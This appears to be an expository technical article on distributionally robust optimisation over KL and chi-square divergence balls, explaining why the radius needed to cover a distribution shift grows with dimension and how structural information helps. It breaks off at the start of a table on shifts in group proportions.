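# Why distributionally robust optimisation over f-divergence balls is too conservative in high dimensions, and how structural information helps

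## What does optimising over an f-divergence ball do?

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a family of methods for making decisions or training predictive models when the probability distribution behind the data is uncertain. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the model with the lowest average loss on the training data, where loss measures how bad a prediction is. DRO picks the model with the lowest worst-case average loss over a set of distributions. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known.

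The choice of set determines how cautious the method is. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, place DRO between two older approaches. If the set holds only the true distribution, DRO reduces to stochastic optimisation, which minimises an ordinary average. If it holds every distribution on the range of possible outcomes, DRO reduces to robust optimisation, which prepares for the worst outcome however unlikely it is. Early work used sets between these extremes that fix a few moments, such as the mean and variance. Kuhn and colleagues point out that very different distributions can share the same moments, so these sets always include implausible ones. From 2013, researchers turned to sets such as the f-divergence ball, which contain every distribution within some distance of one estimated from the data.

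### The problem and its terms

Write P for the nominal distribution, the one the training data come from (or the training sample itself, with equal weight on each point). Write Q for a target distribution that the model may meet in use. For a model with parameters θ and a data point z, which in supervised learning is an input x with its label y, let ℓ(θ; z) be the loss. The DRO problem is

min over θ of max over Q in U of E_Q[ℓ(θ; z)],

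where E_Q is the average under Q and U is the uncertainty set, which many authors call the ambiguity set. The inner maximum is the worst-case risk.

The density ratio r(z) = Q(z)/P(z) is the factor by which Q raises or lowers the probability of a data point. Where r = 2, the point is twice as common in use as in training. The ratio averages to 1 under P, and it turns any average under Q into a weighted average under P: E_Q[ℓ] = E_P[rℓ]. An f-divergence measures how far r strays from 1. Take a convex function f with f(1) = 0 and set

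D_f(Q‖P) = E_P[f(r)].

Convexity makes this quantity non-negative, and it is zero when Q equals P. The f-divergence ball of radius ρ is the set of all Q with D_f(Q‖P) ≤ ρ. Two divergences serve as running examples throughout, always with these conventions and natural logarithms:

KL(Q‖P) = E_P[r log r], the Kullback–Leibler divergence;

χ²(Q‖P) = E_P[(r − 1)²], the chi-square divergence.

Several papers put a factor of ½ in front of the chi-square divergence, so a radius of 0.5 in those papers is a radius of 1 here.

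With either divergence, Q can put no probability where P has none. If P is a sample of n training points, every Q in the ball is therefore a reweighting of those n points, and the density ratio is a list of n weights that average to 1. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, describe the result as a game in which an adversary reweights the losses to make the average as large as possible and the learner then minimises the reweighted average. The adversary moves with full information: it sees the losses first and picks the weights afterwards, as *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (2026) stresses. Its only budget is ρ, and that budget depends on how unequal the weights are, never on which points receive them. (Wasserstein balls, the main rival construction, measure how far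 probability must travel in input space and can reach points outside the sample.)

A ball covers a target distribution Q when it contains Q. The loss under Q then cannot exceed the worst-case risk over the ball. If Q lies outside the ball, the bound may still hold, but it is not guaranteed.

### What the formulation was for

Duchi and Namkoong (2021), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, gave the machine-learning version its standard motivation. They wanted models that perform well over almost all inputs, unlike systems that do well on average but badly in some cases, such as speech recognisers that fail on minority accents. The threats they list are unlabelled subpopulations, unknown changes in the inputs, and unmodelled drift over time.

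Existing methods require information that the modeller often lacks. Domain adaptation needs data from the target, at least unlabelled inputs, and methods that protect the worst group need to know the groups. Optimising over a divergence ball requires neither, only a choice of f and ρ. Duchi and Namkoong acknowledge that their formulation is more conservative than most domain adaptation because it lets the joint distribution of inputs and labels shift, and more conservative than the group methods because it cannot use group information. The joint ball is the unrestricted ball around the full distribution of inputs and labels.

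### The worst case in a KL ball

Fix a model, so that the loss is just a number ℓ attached to each data point. The adversary maximises E_P[rℓ] subject to three conditions: r is nowhere negative, it averages to 1, and E_P[r log r] ≤ ρ. To solve this, put a price λ > 0 on divergence. Every Q in the ball has KL(Q‖P) ≤ ρ, so

E_Q[ℓ] ≤ λρ + ( E_Q[ℓ] − λ·KL(Q‖P) ).

Next, define a tilted distribution Q_λ by the density ratio

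r_λ = exp(ℓ/λ) / E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)].

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives ℓ = λ log r_λ + λ log E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)]. Substitute this for ℓ inside the bracket, and it becomes

λ log E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)] − λ·KL(Q‖Q_λ).

The second term can only lower the total, and it vanishes when Q = Q_λ. So for every λ the worst-case risk is at most λρ + λ log E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)]. The bound is tightest at the λ for which KL(Q_λ‖P) is exactly ρ. There Q_λ is itself a member of the ball and attains the bound, which gives the KL dual:

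worst-case risk = min over λ > 0 of { λρ + λ log E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)] }.

The maximisation over all distributions in the ball is now a minimisation over one number. Kuhn and colleagues derive the same formula from general duality theory. They start with a second multiplier, for the condition that the weights average to 1, and then eliminate it. The worst-case distribution is usually called Gibbs or exponentially tilted, as in *Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention* (2026).

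For a KL ball, the worst-case weights are proportional to exp(ℓ/λ). When the radius is small, λ is large and the weights are nearly equal. As the radius grows, λ falls and the weight concentrates on the highest losses. With a finite sample, a large enough ball allows all the weight to be on the worst point, so λ goes to zero and the worst-case risk is the maximum loss. The exponential also makes the KL ball sensitive to heavy tails, because the worst-case risk is finite only if the moment generating function of the loss exists.

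The worst case has a closed form when P is a normal distribution and the loss is linear in z. The worst-case distribution is then also normal, with the same covariance as P and its mean shifted in the direction that raises the loss fastest, after allowing for the covariance. The worst-case risk is the mean loss plus √(2ρ) times the standard deviation of the loss, with both computed under P. These results hold at every radius ρ.

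### The worst case in a chi-square ball

Here a single inequality does most of the work, and Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, give the argument for a finite sample. Write m for the mean loss under P and Var for its variance. Because r − 1 averages to zero, subtracting a constant from the loss changes nothing:

E_Q[ℓ] − m = E_P[(r − 1)(ℓ − m)].

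By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the right-hand side is at most √(E_P[(r − 1)²]) · √Var, and the first factor is at most √ρ. Hence

worst-case risk ≤ m + √(ρ·Var).

Equality requires r − 1 to be proportional to ℓ − m and to use the whole budget, which leaves one candidate:

r = 1 + √(ρ/Var) · (ℓ − m).

These weights rise in a straight line with the loss, where the KL weights rise exponentially. They are legitimate only if none of them is negative. The smallest weight belongs to the point with the smallest loss, so the formula is exact when

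ρ ≤ Var / (m − smallest loss)²,

and beyond that radius it is only an upper bound. The easy points set the limit, not the hard ones: the formula fails once the adversary would like to take more weight from them than they have.

An exact formula covers larger radii as well. Converted to the convention used here, the dual in Duchi and Namkoong's 2021 paper is

worst-case risk = min over η of { η + √(1 + ρ) · √(E_P[(ℓ − η)₊²]) },

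where (ℓ − η)₊ means ℓ − η if that is positive and zero otherwise. Only losses above the threshold η count, and the points below it have weight zero. Hence the common description of divergence-ball training as control of the tail of the loss.

In classification, let the loss be 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, and suppose the model errs on a fraction p of the training distribution. The variance of the loss is p(1 − p), so the worst-case error rate is p + √(ρp(1 − p)) for ρ up to (1 − p)/p. A model with 10% error has a worst-case error of 40% at radius 1 and 100% at radius 9, where the ball contains the distribution made up entirely of the model's mistakes.

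At small radii the choice of f hardly matters. Kuhn and colleagues prove that for any smooth f, scaled so that its second derivative at 1 equals 2, and any bounded loss, the worst-case risk is m + √(ρ·Var) plus terms that shrink faster than √ρ. KL has second derivative 1, so a small KL radius of ρ has about the same effect as a chi-square radius of 2ρ. At large radii f matters a good deal, because an f that penalises large density ratios more steeply gives a smaller ball and a milder worst case.

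### The worst subpopulation of a given size

A related measure caps r at 1/α instead of penalising it. The adversary then gives the maximum weight to the fraction α of the data with the highest losses and drops the rest. The resulting worst-case risk is the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level α, the average loss over the worst subpopulation that makes up a share α of P. CVaR is the limiting member of the divergence family, and practitioners find it the easiest to interpret, because a minimum group size of 10% means more to most people than a value of ρ.

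Duchi and Namkoong illustrate what their method can achieve without group labels using a population made of several hidden groups, each with its own mean. They estimate one vector to represent all the groups under squared loss. With α = 1, the estimate is the ordinary average, which large groups dominate. As α shrinks to zero, the estimate approaches the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses all the group means. Someone who knew the groups and wanted to protect the worst-off one would choose the same point. Duchi and Namkoong concede that, for an arbitrary f and ρ, it is hard to determine what subpopulation size the ball corresponds to.

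### Five data points

If a model has losses of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 on five equally likely training points, the mean and variance of the loss are both 2. The chi-square formula is then exact for ρ up to 2/(2 − 0)² = 0.5.

At ρ = 0.08 the slope √(ρ/Var) is 0.2, so each extra unit of loss adds 0.2 to the weight, and the worst-case risk is 2 + √0.16 = 2.4. At ρ = 1 the straight line would give the easiest point a weight of 1 − 2√0.5, about −0.41, but weights can't be negative. The adversary therefore gives the two easiest points zero weight and spreads all the weight over the other three. The simple formula gives a worst-case risk of 3.41, while the true value is 3.37. For comparison, the table also includes KL balls at half the chi-square radius, where λ is about 4.93 and 1.16 respectively.

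| Ball | Weights on losses 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|
| none (ERM) | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.00 |
| chi-square, ρ = 0.08 | 0.60, 0.80, 1.00, 1.20, 1.40 | 2.40 |
| KL, ρ = 0.04 | 0.64, 0.78, 0.96, 1.18, 1.44 | 2.40 |
| chi-square, ρ = 1 | 0, 0, 0.75, 1.67, 2.58 | 3.37 |
| KL, ρ = 0.5 | 0.09, 0.22, 0.52, 1.24, 2.92 | 3.33 |
| CVaR, α = 0.4 | 0, 0, 0, 2.50, 2.50 | 3.50 |

The two small balls give nearly the same weights. With the larger balls, chi-square puts no weight on the easy points, while KL keeps a little weight on every point and puts more on the worst one. The distribution that puts all its weight on the worst point has chi-square divergence 4 and KL divergence log 5, about 1.61. Once a ball's radius reaches the corresponding value, the worst-case risk is 4, whatever the other losses are.

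### Two different jobs for the radius

The same formulas appear in two bodies of work that use ρ for different purposes, and it is easy to apply a result from one to the other by mistake.

The first use of the ball is to protect against sampling error. Even when training data and future data come from the same distribution, a model fitted to only n points has an average loss on those points that understates its expected loss. A small ball around the sample corrects for this. Its radius shrinks like 1/n, so the mean-plus-standard-deviation formula adds a penalty of order √(Var/n), the usual scale of statistical error. *Statistics of Robust Optimization* (2016) describes the effect as a correction for the optimism of the sample average. Duchi and Namkoong's 2016 paper shows that for a bounded loss with positive variance, the formula is exact with high probability once n is large enough, because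 the weights all approach 1 and none is close to zero.

The second use of the ball is to protect against a real change of distribution between training and use. More data does not make such a change smaller, so the radius stays fixed as n grows. Hu and colleagues explain in a footnote that work with a shrinking radius assumes no shift and guards against errors from having a finite sample, whereas they use the same positive radius for the population and the sample.

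With 10,000 training points and a chi-square radius of 10/n, the worst-case risk exceeds the mean loss by about 0.03 standard deviations. With a fixed radius of 1, the excess can be as large as one standard deviation at any sample size.

Much of the theory concerns guarding against sampling error. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) observes that most generalisation bounds for DRO need the radius to vanish as n grows, so they do not directly describe performance in a shifted target environment. When the aim is to guard against distribution shift, the data alone do not determine the radius. It must be large enough for the set to contain the shifted distribution (*Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing*, 2024), and it may also depend on the decision maker's attitude to risk (*Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, 2024).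 From here on, the radius stays fixed as n grows.

### Conservatism and how to measure it

Critics have long called DRO too conservative, often without quantifying the claim. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) calls it a quirk of the literature that robustness, which researchers claim to optimise, "is not even measured". Conservatism here means both the amount by which the worst-case risk exceeds the loss under plausible shifts and the ordinary accuracy lost in guarding against that excess.

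For the five data points, the worst-case weights at ρ = 0.08 are 0.6, 0.8, 1, 1.2 and 1.4, from the lowest-loss point to the highest. Assigning the same weights in any other order leaves the divergence at 0.08, but only one of the 120 possible orders gives a loss of 2.4. The average loss over all 120 is 2.0, the same as with no shift. If the order that arises in practice is unrelated to the model's losses, the worst-case risk therefore overstates the loss by 0.4 on average.

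For a known target distribution one can also measure the excess in units of radius. As long as the chi-square formula is exact and Q raises the loss, the worst-case risk reaches the loss under Q at the radius

(E_Q[ℓ] − E_P[ℓ])² / Var_P(ℓ).

Suppose the weights are, in order, 0.8, 1, 0.6, 1.4 and 1.2. The loss under this Q is 2.24, and a ball of radius 0.029 already gives a valid bound on it, but the ball needs a radius of 0.08 to cover Q. Kuhn and colleagues show that, in general, χ²(Q‖P) is the largest value this ratio can take when any bounded function replaces the loss. A ball that covers Q must therefore be large enough for whatever feature of the data the shift changes most, even if the model's loss barely depends on that feature. A shift that touches many variables changes many such features, and the radius grows accordingly.

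The second part of conservatism can be seen only after training, by comparing the robust model with the ERM model on the nominal distribution and then on the targets of interest. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* makes this comparison more systematic by plotting mean cost against worst-case sensitivity, which is how strongly the expected cost reacts to the worst small change in the distribution. This sensitivity is a measure of the spread of the cost. For a chi-square ball, it is the standard deviation of the loss, which is the slope of the worst-case risk in √ρ. DRO solutions trace out a nearly optimal trade-off between mean cost and worst-case sensitivity.

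Duchi and Namkoong compared the chi-square model with ERM on digit classification. They trained both on handwritten digits mixed with 0 to 10% typewritten ones, without marking which were typewritten. On handwritten test digits, the chi-square model was at most 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points less accurate than ERM. On typewritten digits it was 1 to 2 points more accurate, and up to 9 points more accurate on the digit 9. The loss in ordinary accuracy was small, but the gain was also modest for a method designed to handle hidden minorities. They suspected that the typewritten test set was not the worst case the model was trained against, and wrote that the procedure "can be conservative".

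## Why does the radius needed to cover a shift grow with dimension?

A shift that barely changes any one variable can still put the target distribution far from the nominal one if it changes many variables at once. A joint ball needs a large radius to cover such a shift, and a ball that large also contains distributions unrelated to the shift.

### How divergences combine over independent variables

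Suppose a data point consists of d variables that are independent under P and also under Q. The density ratio of the whole is then the product of the ratios of the single variables:

r(x) = r₁(x₁) · r₂(x₂) · … · r_d(x_d).

KL is the average of log r under Q, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. So KL adds:

KL(Q‖P) = KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KL_d.

This is a textbook fact, which *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) proves in the same way. For chi-square, note that r averages to 1 under P, so E_P[(r − 1)²] = E_P[r²] − 1. The average of a product of independent factors is the product of their averages. So one plus chi-square multiplies:

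1 + χ²(Q‖P) = (1 + χ²₁) · (1 + χ²₂) · … · (1 + χ²_d).

If each variable shifts by the same amount, KL grows in proportion to their number and chi-square grows exponentially.

Choosing a different f does not avoid the growth. In *A Complete Characterization of Tensorizable f-divergences*, Cruz, Calmon and Yu (2026) proved that if the joint divergence over two independent variables depends only on their separate divergences D₁ and D₂, it must equal D₁ + D₂ + γD₁D₂ for some constant γ. KL has γ = 0 and chi-square has γ = 1. The squared Hellinger distance, another common choice, has a negative γ and so grows more slowly, but only because it has a maximum. A ball whose radius reaches that maximum contains every distribution. Total variation distance follows no such rule, which is why *Private Mean Estimation with Person-Level Differential Privacy* (2024) switches to KL for its calculations over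 many variables.

### A tenth of a standard deviation in every variable

Let P be standard normal in each of d independent coordinates, and let Q move every mean up by δ. For one coordinate the density ratio is r(x) = exp(δx − δ²/2). Under Q the average of x is δ, so KL = δ² − δ²/2 = δ²/2. Under P the average of r² = exp(2δx − δ²) is exp(2δ² − δ²) = exp(δ²). Over all d coordinates, then,

KL = dδ²/2 and χ² = exp(dδ²) − 1.

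Take δ = 0.1. In any single variable the shift is hard to see, since the two normal curves overlap by 96%. Now consider a classifier with a 5% error rate under P, and give the ball exactly the radius that covers Q. The loss has only two values, so the worst-case KL weights do too: q/p on the mistakes and (1 − q)/(1 − p) on everything else, where p is the error rate under P and q the worst-case rate. The adversary uses its whole budget when

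q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = ρ.

Solving for q, and using the formula from the previous section for chi-square, gives these values:

| Shifted coordinates | KL radius | Worst-case error, KL ball | Chi-square radius | Worst-case error, chi-square ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 13% | 0.105 | 12% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 38% | 1.72 | 34% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 100% | 22,025 | 100% |

The last row follows from the fact that restricting P to an event of probability p multiplies the density there by 1/p, which makes the KL divergence log(1/p). Balsubramani (2026), in *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events*, uses the same identity to get exact probabilities for samples that fall entirely inside one set. For p = 0.05 the divergence is log 20, about 3 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms). The KL ball therefore contains the distribution made up entirely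 of the classifier's mistakes from 600 coordinates on. The chi-square ball contains it from 300 coordinates, and a squared Hellinger ball from about 1,200.

The shift's effect on the error rate depends on where the classifier makes mistakes. If it errs exactly when the first coordinate exceeds 1.645, its error rises from 5% to 6.1%, whatever d is. The most harmful arrangement puts the mistakes where the sum of all the coordinates is largest, because by the Neyman–Pearson lemma no other event with probability 5% before the shift has a higher probability under Q. The error then rises to 9%, 26% and 94% for the three values of d. So most of the gap between 6% and 100% comes from assuming that the mistakes lie in the direction of the shift, and very little comes from the odd shape of the worst-case distribution.

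The large radius correctly reflects how far apart P and Q are as joint distributions. At d = 1,000, the sum of the coordinates moves by 3.16 of its own standard deviations. Someone who sees a single data point, equally likely to come from P or Q, can tell which one it came from with 94% accuracy, against 56% at d = 10. However, the joint ball lets the adversary use all of that distance to increase one model's loss.

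A linear loss shows the size of the mismatch. Let the loss be the first coordinate, ℓ = x₁. The shift raises its mean by δ. The worst case over a KL ball raises it by √(2ρ) standard deviations, which at the covering radius is δ√d:

| Shifted coordinates | True rise in loss | Rise over the KL ball |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 3.16 |

A radius of δ²/2 = 0.005 would give a valid bound on this loss, but covering Q takes a radius d times as large. The true rise is often no larger for losses that use every coordinate. If ℓ is a weighted sum with weights w₁, …, w_d whose squares add to 1, the true rise is δ(w₁ + … + w_d). This reaches δ√d only when all the weights are equal. If the weights have random signs, the rise is typically of size δ.

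### The same limit without normal distributions

*Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) studies this effect by starting from a bound on the divergence between two groups, people who received a treatment and people who did not. Standard methods for comparing them assume "strict overlap", which means that the chance of treatment, given everything recorded about a person, lies between η and 1 − η. This assumption bounds the density ratio between the two groups, and hence their chi-square divergence, by a number that does not depend on how many variables the study records.

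From there the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality does the rest, as it did for the worst-case risk. Applied to a chi-square ball, the argument says that for every Q in the ball,

length of the mean shift ≤ √(ρv),

where v is the largest variance that P has in any direction. For uncorrelated variables with unit variance, v = 1, and the average shift per variable is at most √(ρ/d). A ball of radius 1 in 1,000 dimensions therefore covers no distribution whose means move by more than 0.032 standard deviations on average. Q can have any shape and any dependence between variables. In the treatment setting, with half the people treated and η = 0.1, the average difference in means is at most 0.27 standard deviations over 100 uncorrelated variables and 0.027 over 10,000. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that investigators probably assume more than they realise.

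Some mild shifts lie outside a given type of ball, however large its radius. As D'Amour and colleagues remark, if both distributions are normal, a bound on the density ratio forces them to be identical. The uncertainty set behind CVaR caps this ratio at 1/α, so it never covers a mean shift in a normal variable, however small. Chi-square balls similarly fail to cover some changes in variance. *Practical and Consistent Estimation of f-Divergences* (2019) gives a closed form for the chi-square divergence between normal distributions, which is infinite once the target variance is twice the nominal one. Smaller changes compound across dimensions. Increasing the variance of each of 1,000 independent normal variables by 10% gives a chi-square divergence of about 151 and a KL divergence of about 2.3.

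### What counts as a large shift

Dimension matters when someone chooses ρ large enough to contain a shift. A ball of fixed radius is no more conservative in high dimensions, because the dual formulas depend on P only through the distribution of the loss, and the loss is a single number per data point. Two models with the same loss distribution have the same worst-case risk at the same ρ, even if one takes two inputs and the other two million.

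Even then, the required radius grows with the number of variables that shift, not the number recorded. If 10 of 1,000 independent variables shift, the other 990 have a density ratio of 1 and add nothing, so the KL divergence at δ = 0.1 is 0.05, as in the first row of the table.

Correlation can reduce the cost or raise it enormously. If P is normal with covariance matrix Σ, and Q has the same covariance but a mean shifted by the vector μ, then

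KL = ½ μᵀΣ⁻¹μ and χ² = exp(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ) − 1.

*ProxPI* (2026), a paper on control by random sampling, derives the chi-square formula for general covariances. The quantity μᵀΣ⁻¹μ is the squared length of the shift, measured relative to the spread of P in each direction. If every pair among 1,000 variables has a correlation of 0.3 and all the means rise by 0.1 standard deviations, the KL divergence is 0.017, compared with 5 for independent variables. It is smaller because the correlated variables share a common factor, and a small movement of that factor moves them all.

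Covering a shift that goes against the correlations in P requires a larger radius. Suppose two thermometers in one room have readings with a correlation of 0.99. If both read 0.1 standard deviations higher, the KL divergence is 0.005. If one reads higher and the other lower by the same amount, it is 1.0, the same as for shifting 200 independent variables by 0.1 standard deviations each. The difference between the two readings hardly varies under P, so even a slight change in it is improbable. High-dimensional data such as images have many directions with this little variance, since neighbouring pixels are usually almost equal. Adding a faint pattern that makes them differ can produce a very large divergence, or an infinite one if P has no variance in that direction.

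For distributions of any shape, the chain rule replaces the covariance formula. It splits KL into one term per variable. Each term compares the variable's conditional distribution given the earlier variables under Q with the one under P, averaged over Q. A variable therefore adds to the divergence only if it carries information about the shift that the earlier variables lack. D'Amour and colleagues use this to restate their result. If the total KL stays bounded as variables are added, the average new information per variable must shrink like 1/d.

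### Why a simpler description of the shift helps

Let T be any summary of a data point, such as one of its variables, a group label or an average. The density ratio of T at a value t is the average of r over the points with that value:

r_T(t) = E_P[r | T = t].

Because f is convex, f of an average is at most the average of f. Averaging over t as well gives

D_f(Q_T‖P_T) ≤ D_f(Q‖P),

where P_T and Q_T are the distributions of T. This is the data-processing inequality: summarising the data never increases the divergence. The two sides are equal if r takes the same value at all points that share a value of T.

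If the loss depends only on T, the ball need only cover the distribution of T. For ℓ = x₁ in the normal example at d = 1,000, a ball around the distribution of x₁ needs a radius of 0.005, while the joint ball needs a radius of 5. The worst-case rise over the smaller ball is √(2 × 0.005) = 0.1, which equals the true rise.

The modeller can also use knowledge of how the shift acts to restrict the set. In the normal example, r depends on the data only through the sum S of the coordinates, so the data-processing inequality holds with equality. The distribution of S therefore also moves by 5 nats, and the radius is no smaller. But the modeller can let the distribution of S change within 5 nats while holding the distribution of the data given S fixed. The adversary can then favour only certain values of S, not individual points with a high x₁. The average of x₁ given S is S/d, which has a standard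 deviation of 1/√d, so the worst-case rise is √10/√1,000 = 0.1. This is again the true value, whereas the joint ball of the same radius gives 3.16.

Equality also explains why a small radius can cover some shifts in very high-dimensional data. If two groups change from equal shares to 60:40 and each group stays the same internally, the density ratio depends only on the group label. The KL divergence is 0.02 whether a data point has ten variables or a million. D'Amour and colleagues describe the same exception in their setting. If treatment depends only on a few variables, or on a hidden class, then overlap in that summary guarantees overlap in the full list of variables. The guarantee requires the summary to be complete. If Q also changes the distribution of the rest of the data given T, it lies outside the restricted set at any radius.

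### What changes with a finite sample

The calculations above centre the ball on the true P. In practice it is centred on a sample of n training points, so a KL or chi-square ball contains only reweightings of those points. When the inputs are continuous, these reweightings include neither Q nor even P. More generally, Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023) state in *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* that a ball around the sample contains no continuous distribution until its radius reaches a threshold that depends on f, at which point it contains all distributions. For KL and chi-square the threshold is infinite.

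A natural substitute is to require that the ball contain the sample reweighted by the true density ratio. But once the KL radius reaches log n, the worst-case risk is the largest loss in the training set, as in the example with five data points. The shift in 1,000 coordinates has a KL divergence of 5 nats, and a ball of that radius reaches this limit for samples of up to 148 points. In 2,000 coordinates, the limit is reached for samples of up to 22,026 points. The chi-square radius at which this happens is n − 1, so the corresponding sample sizes are 22,026 and about 485 million. A ball can be close to useless at a much smaller radius. With 10,000 training points and a KL radius of 5, for example, the adversary can put all the weight on the worst 68.

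Liu and colleagues show that the lack of coverage has consequences even in one dimension and with no shift at all. Let the data be uniform on the interval from −1 to 1. For any radius there is a continuous loss for which, with probability one, some decision has a true expected cost above its worst-case cost over the KL ball. (They put the arguments of the divergence in the opposite order, so that their ball can include points outside the sample.)

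Their remedy is smoothing. The adversary may first move the sample by a small distance ε, in a metric that takes account of how close outcomes are, and then spend the KL budget r. In one version, the probability that any decision costs more than its smoothed worst case is at most

(8/ε)^C · exp(−rn),

where C is the number of balls of radius ε/2 needed to cover the space of outcomes. For a fixed space, a radius that shrinks like 1/n is enough. But C grows exponentially with dimension. For a ten-dimensional unit cube and ε = 0.5 it is at least 411,000, so at r = 1 the bound says nothing until n passes 1.1 million. Discrete data do not avoid this. When the data can take K different values, the corresponding guarantee has (n + 1)^K in front of the exponential. Twenty yes-or-no variables have about a million combinations, and with a million data points the guarantee requires a radius of more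 than 14 nats to protect against sampling error alone.

A ball built for large shifts also makes the worst-case risk harder to learn. Duchi and Namkoong analyse bounded losses and divergences for which f(t) grows like t^k, with k above 1. In the worst case over data distributions, the error of the best possible method shrinks like n^(−1/k*) or n^(−1/2), whichever is slower, where k* = k/(k − 1). Minimising the worst-case risk on the sample achieves this rate up to a logarithmic factor. Chi-square has k = 2 and keeps the usual rate of n^(−1/2). With k = 1.5 the rate is n^(−1/3), so halving the error takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for chi-square. For KL, f grows more slowly than any power above 1, and the lower bounds then imply that no method can achieve a rate of n^(−a) for any a above zero.

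Their proofs use a loss that is zero except on a rare event. A sample of a million points has a 37% chance of missing an event of probability one in a million. A KL ball of radius 0.5 allows the probability of that event to rise to 5%, and a ball of radius 5 allows 41%. No method can estimate a worst case that depends so heavily on events the sample may not contain. The chi-square balls for the same two shifts allow the probability to rise to 0.13% and 15%.

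The radius ρ changes the constant in the error rate but not the exponent of the sample size n. For chi-square, the lower bound on the error is proportional to √(ρ/n) once n is large enough, so the data needed for a given accuracy grow in proportion to ρ. In the normal example, increasing the number of shifted coordinates from 100 to 1,000 multiplies the data needed by about 12,800. These are worst cases over data distributions, however. For a fixed distribution and a sufficiently regular problem, Duchi and Namkoong recover the usual √n convergence. Their upper and lower bounds depend differently on the dimension of the model, and they leave that gap open.

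### What happens without coverage

Methods whose radius shrinks like 1/n avoid these difficulties because they don't require the ball to contain the true distribution. Balsubramani notes that such a ball may contain it with small or even zero probability and still deliver the guarantee that coverage was meant to provide. The small ball adds a margin of order √(Var/n), which depends on the variance of the one-dimensional loss. The number of inputs matters only indirectly, through how many different losses the model class can produce. Liu and colleagues point out that this approach needs a limit on the complexity of that class, whereas the coverage approach does not.

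Collecting more data reduces sampling error but not the size of a shift. With 1,000 independent normal inputs and the earlier radius of 10/n for n = 10,000, a chi-square ball around P covers mean shifts of about 0.001 standard deviations per input. If the means move by 0.1 and the loss is x₁, the expected loss rises by 0.1, but the ball allows for a rise of only 0.03. With a million points it allows for only 0.003, so the bound becomes less adequate as n grows.

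A fixed radius too small to cover the target distribution can still help. For Wasserstein balls, *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* bounds the robust model's excess loss under the target, and two terms in the bound depend on the radius. As the radius grows, the term for the remaining distance from the ball to the target shrinks, while the penalty for extra caution increases. The bound may therefore be smallest at a radius that does not cover the target.

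How far the radius can fall below the covering radius depends on which models training can choose from, because the guarantee must hold for whichever one it returns. For the single loss ℓ = x₁, a KL radius of δ²/2 gave a valid bound. Suppose instead that the possible losses are weighted sums of at most s inputs, with squared weights adding to 1. The shift can then raise the loss by up to δ√s, and the smallest radius that gives a valid bound for all of these losses is sδ²/2. If the model may use all d inputs, this equals the covering radius.

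Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024), in *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*, reach a related conclusion for samples that an adversary has partly corrupted. They agree that coverage is sufficient but not necessary for a guarantee, and look for the smallest set that provides one. With no assumptions about the true distribution, this set is built from KL and total variation distance and is still very large. For any given outcome, it contains a distribution that places a fixed amount of probability there, so an unbounded loss has an infinite worst case. If the true distribution is known to belong to a parametric family, they can discard the distributions outside that family. When the family consists of shifted copies of one log-concave density, such as the normal, the remaining set is never wider than a confidence set based on Peter Huber's 1964 robust estimator. They therefore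 attribute DRO's conservatism to the lack of assumptions about the distribution, not to worst-case optimisation itself.

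## What does the ball guard against that a structured shift never does?

A joint ball can be far too cautious even when a small radius is enough to cover the expected shift, as it is for a change in group proportions. The radius limits only how much the distribution changes, so the adversary can change something other than the group proportions, even if the radius was chosen with them in mind.

### How the adversary spends the budget

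Let T again be a summary of a data point, and suppose it is the part that really shifts, such as a group label. The density ratio of the whole point is a product, r = r_T · s, where s compares the rest of the data given T under Q and under P. Taking logarithms and averaging under Q gives the chain rule in two parts:

KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q_T‖P_T) + E_Q[KL of the rest of the data given T].

A structured shift that changes only T has s = 1 everywhere, so the second term is zero and the first term is the covering radius. But the ball limits only the sum of the two terms, so at the same radius it also contains distributions that leave T unchanged and have all their divergence in the second term.

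For a chi-square ball, the formulas derived earlier show how the worst case divides the budget. While the simple formula is exact, the worst-case weights satisfy r − 1 = √(ρ/Var) · (ℓ − m). Averaging over all points with the same value of T gives

r_T − 1 = √(ρ/Var) · (m_T − m),

where m_T is the mean loss at that value. The divergence of T is therefore ρ · Var(m_T)/Var(ℓ). In other words, the share of the budget that goes to T equals the share of the loss variance that T explains. In classification that share is usually tiny, because most of the variation in loss lies between the points a model gets right and the points it gets wrong within the same group.

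### Two groups whose proportions change

Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, work out the radius for exactly this kind of shift. They study predictors whose users may come from a population with a different demographic make-up from the training data. The distribution of inputs and labels within each group stays fixed, and only the group's share moves, from p₁ in training to π in use. The KL divergence is then that of a two-outcome variable:

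π log(π/p₁) + (1 − π) log((1 − π)/(1 − p₁)).

To cover a range of shares, the radius must equal the larger of the values at the two ends. The table gives the radii that Taturyan and colleagues report. The figure in brackets is the worst-case error over a ball of that radius for a classifier with 10% training error, calculated from the two-outcome formula in the previous section.

| Group's share in training | Share in use 10–90% | Share in use 20–80% | Share in use 30–70% |
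|---|---|---|---|
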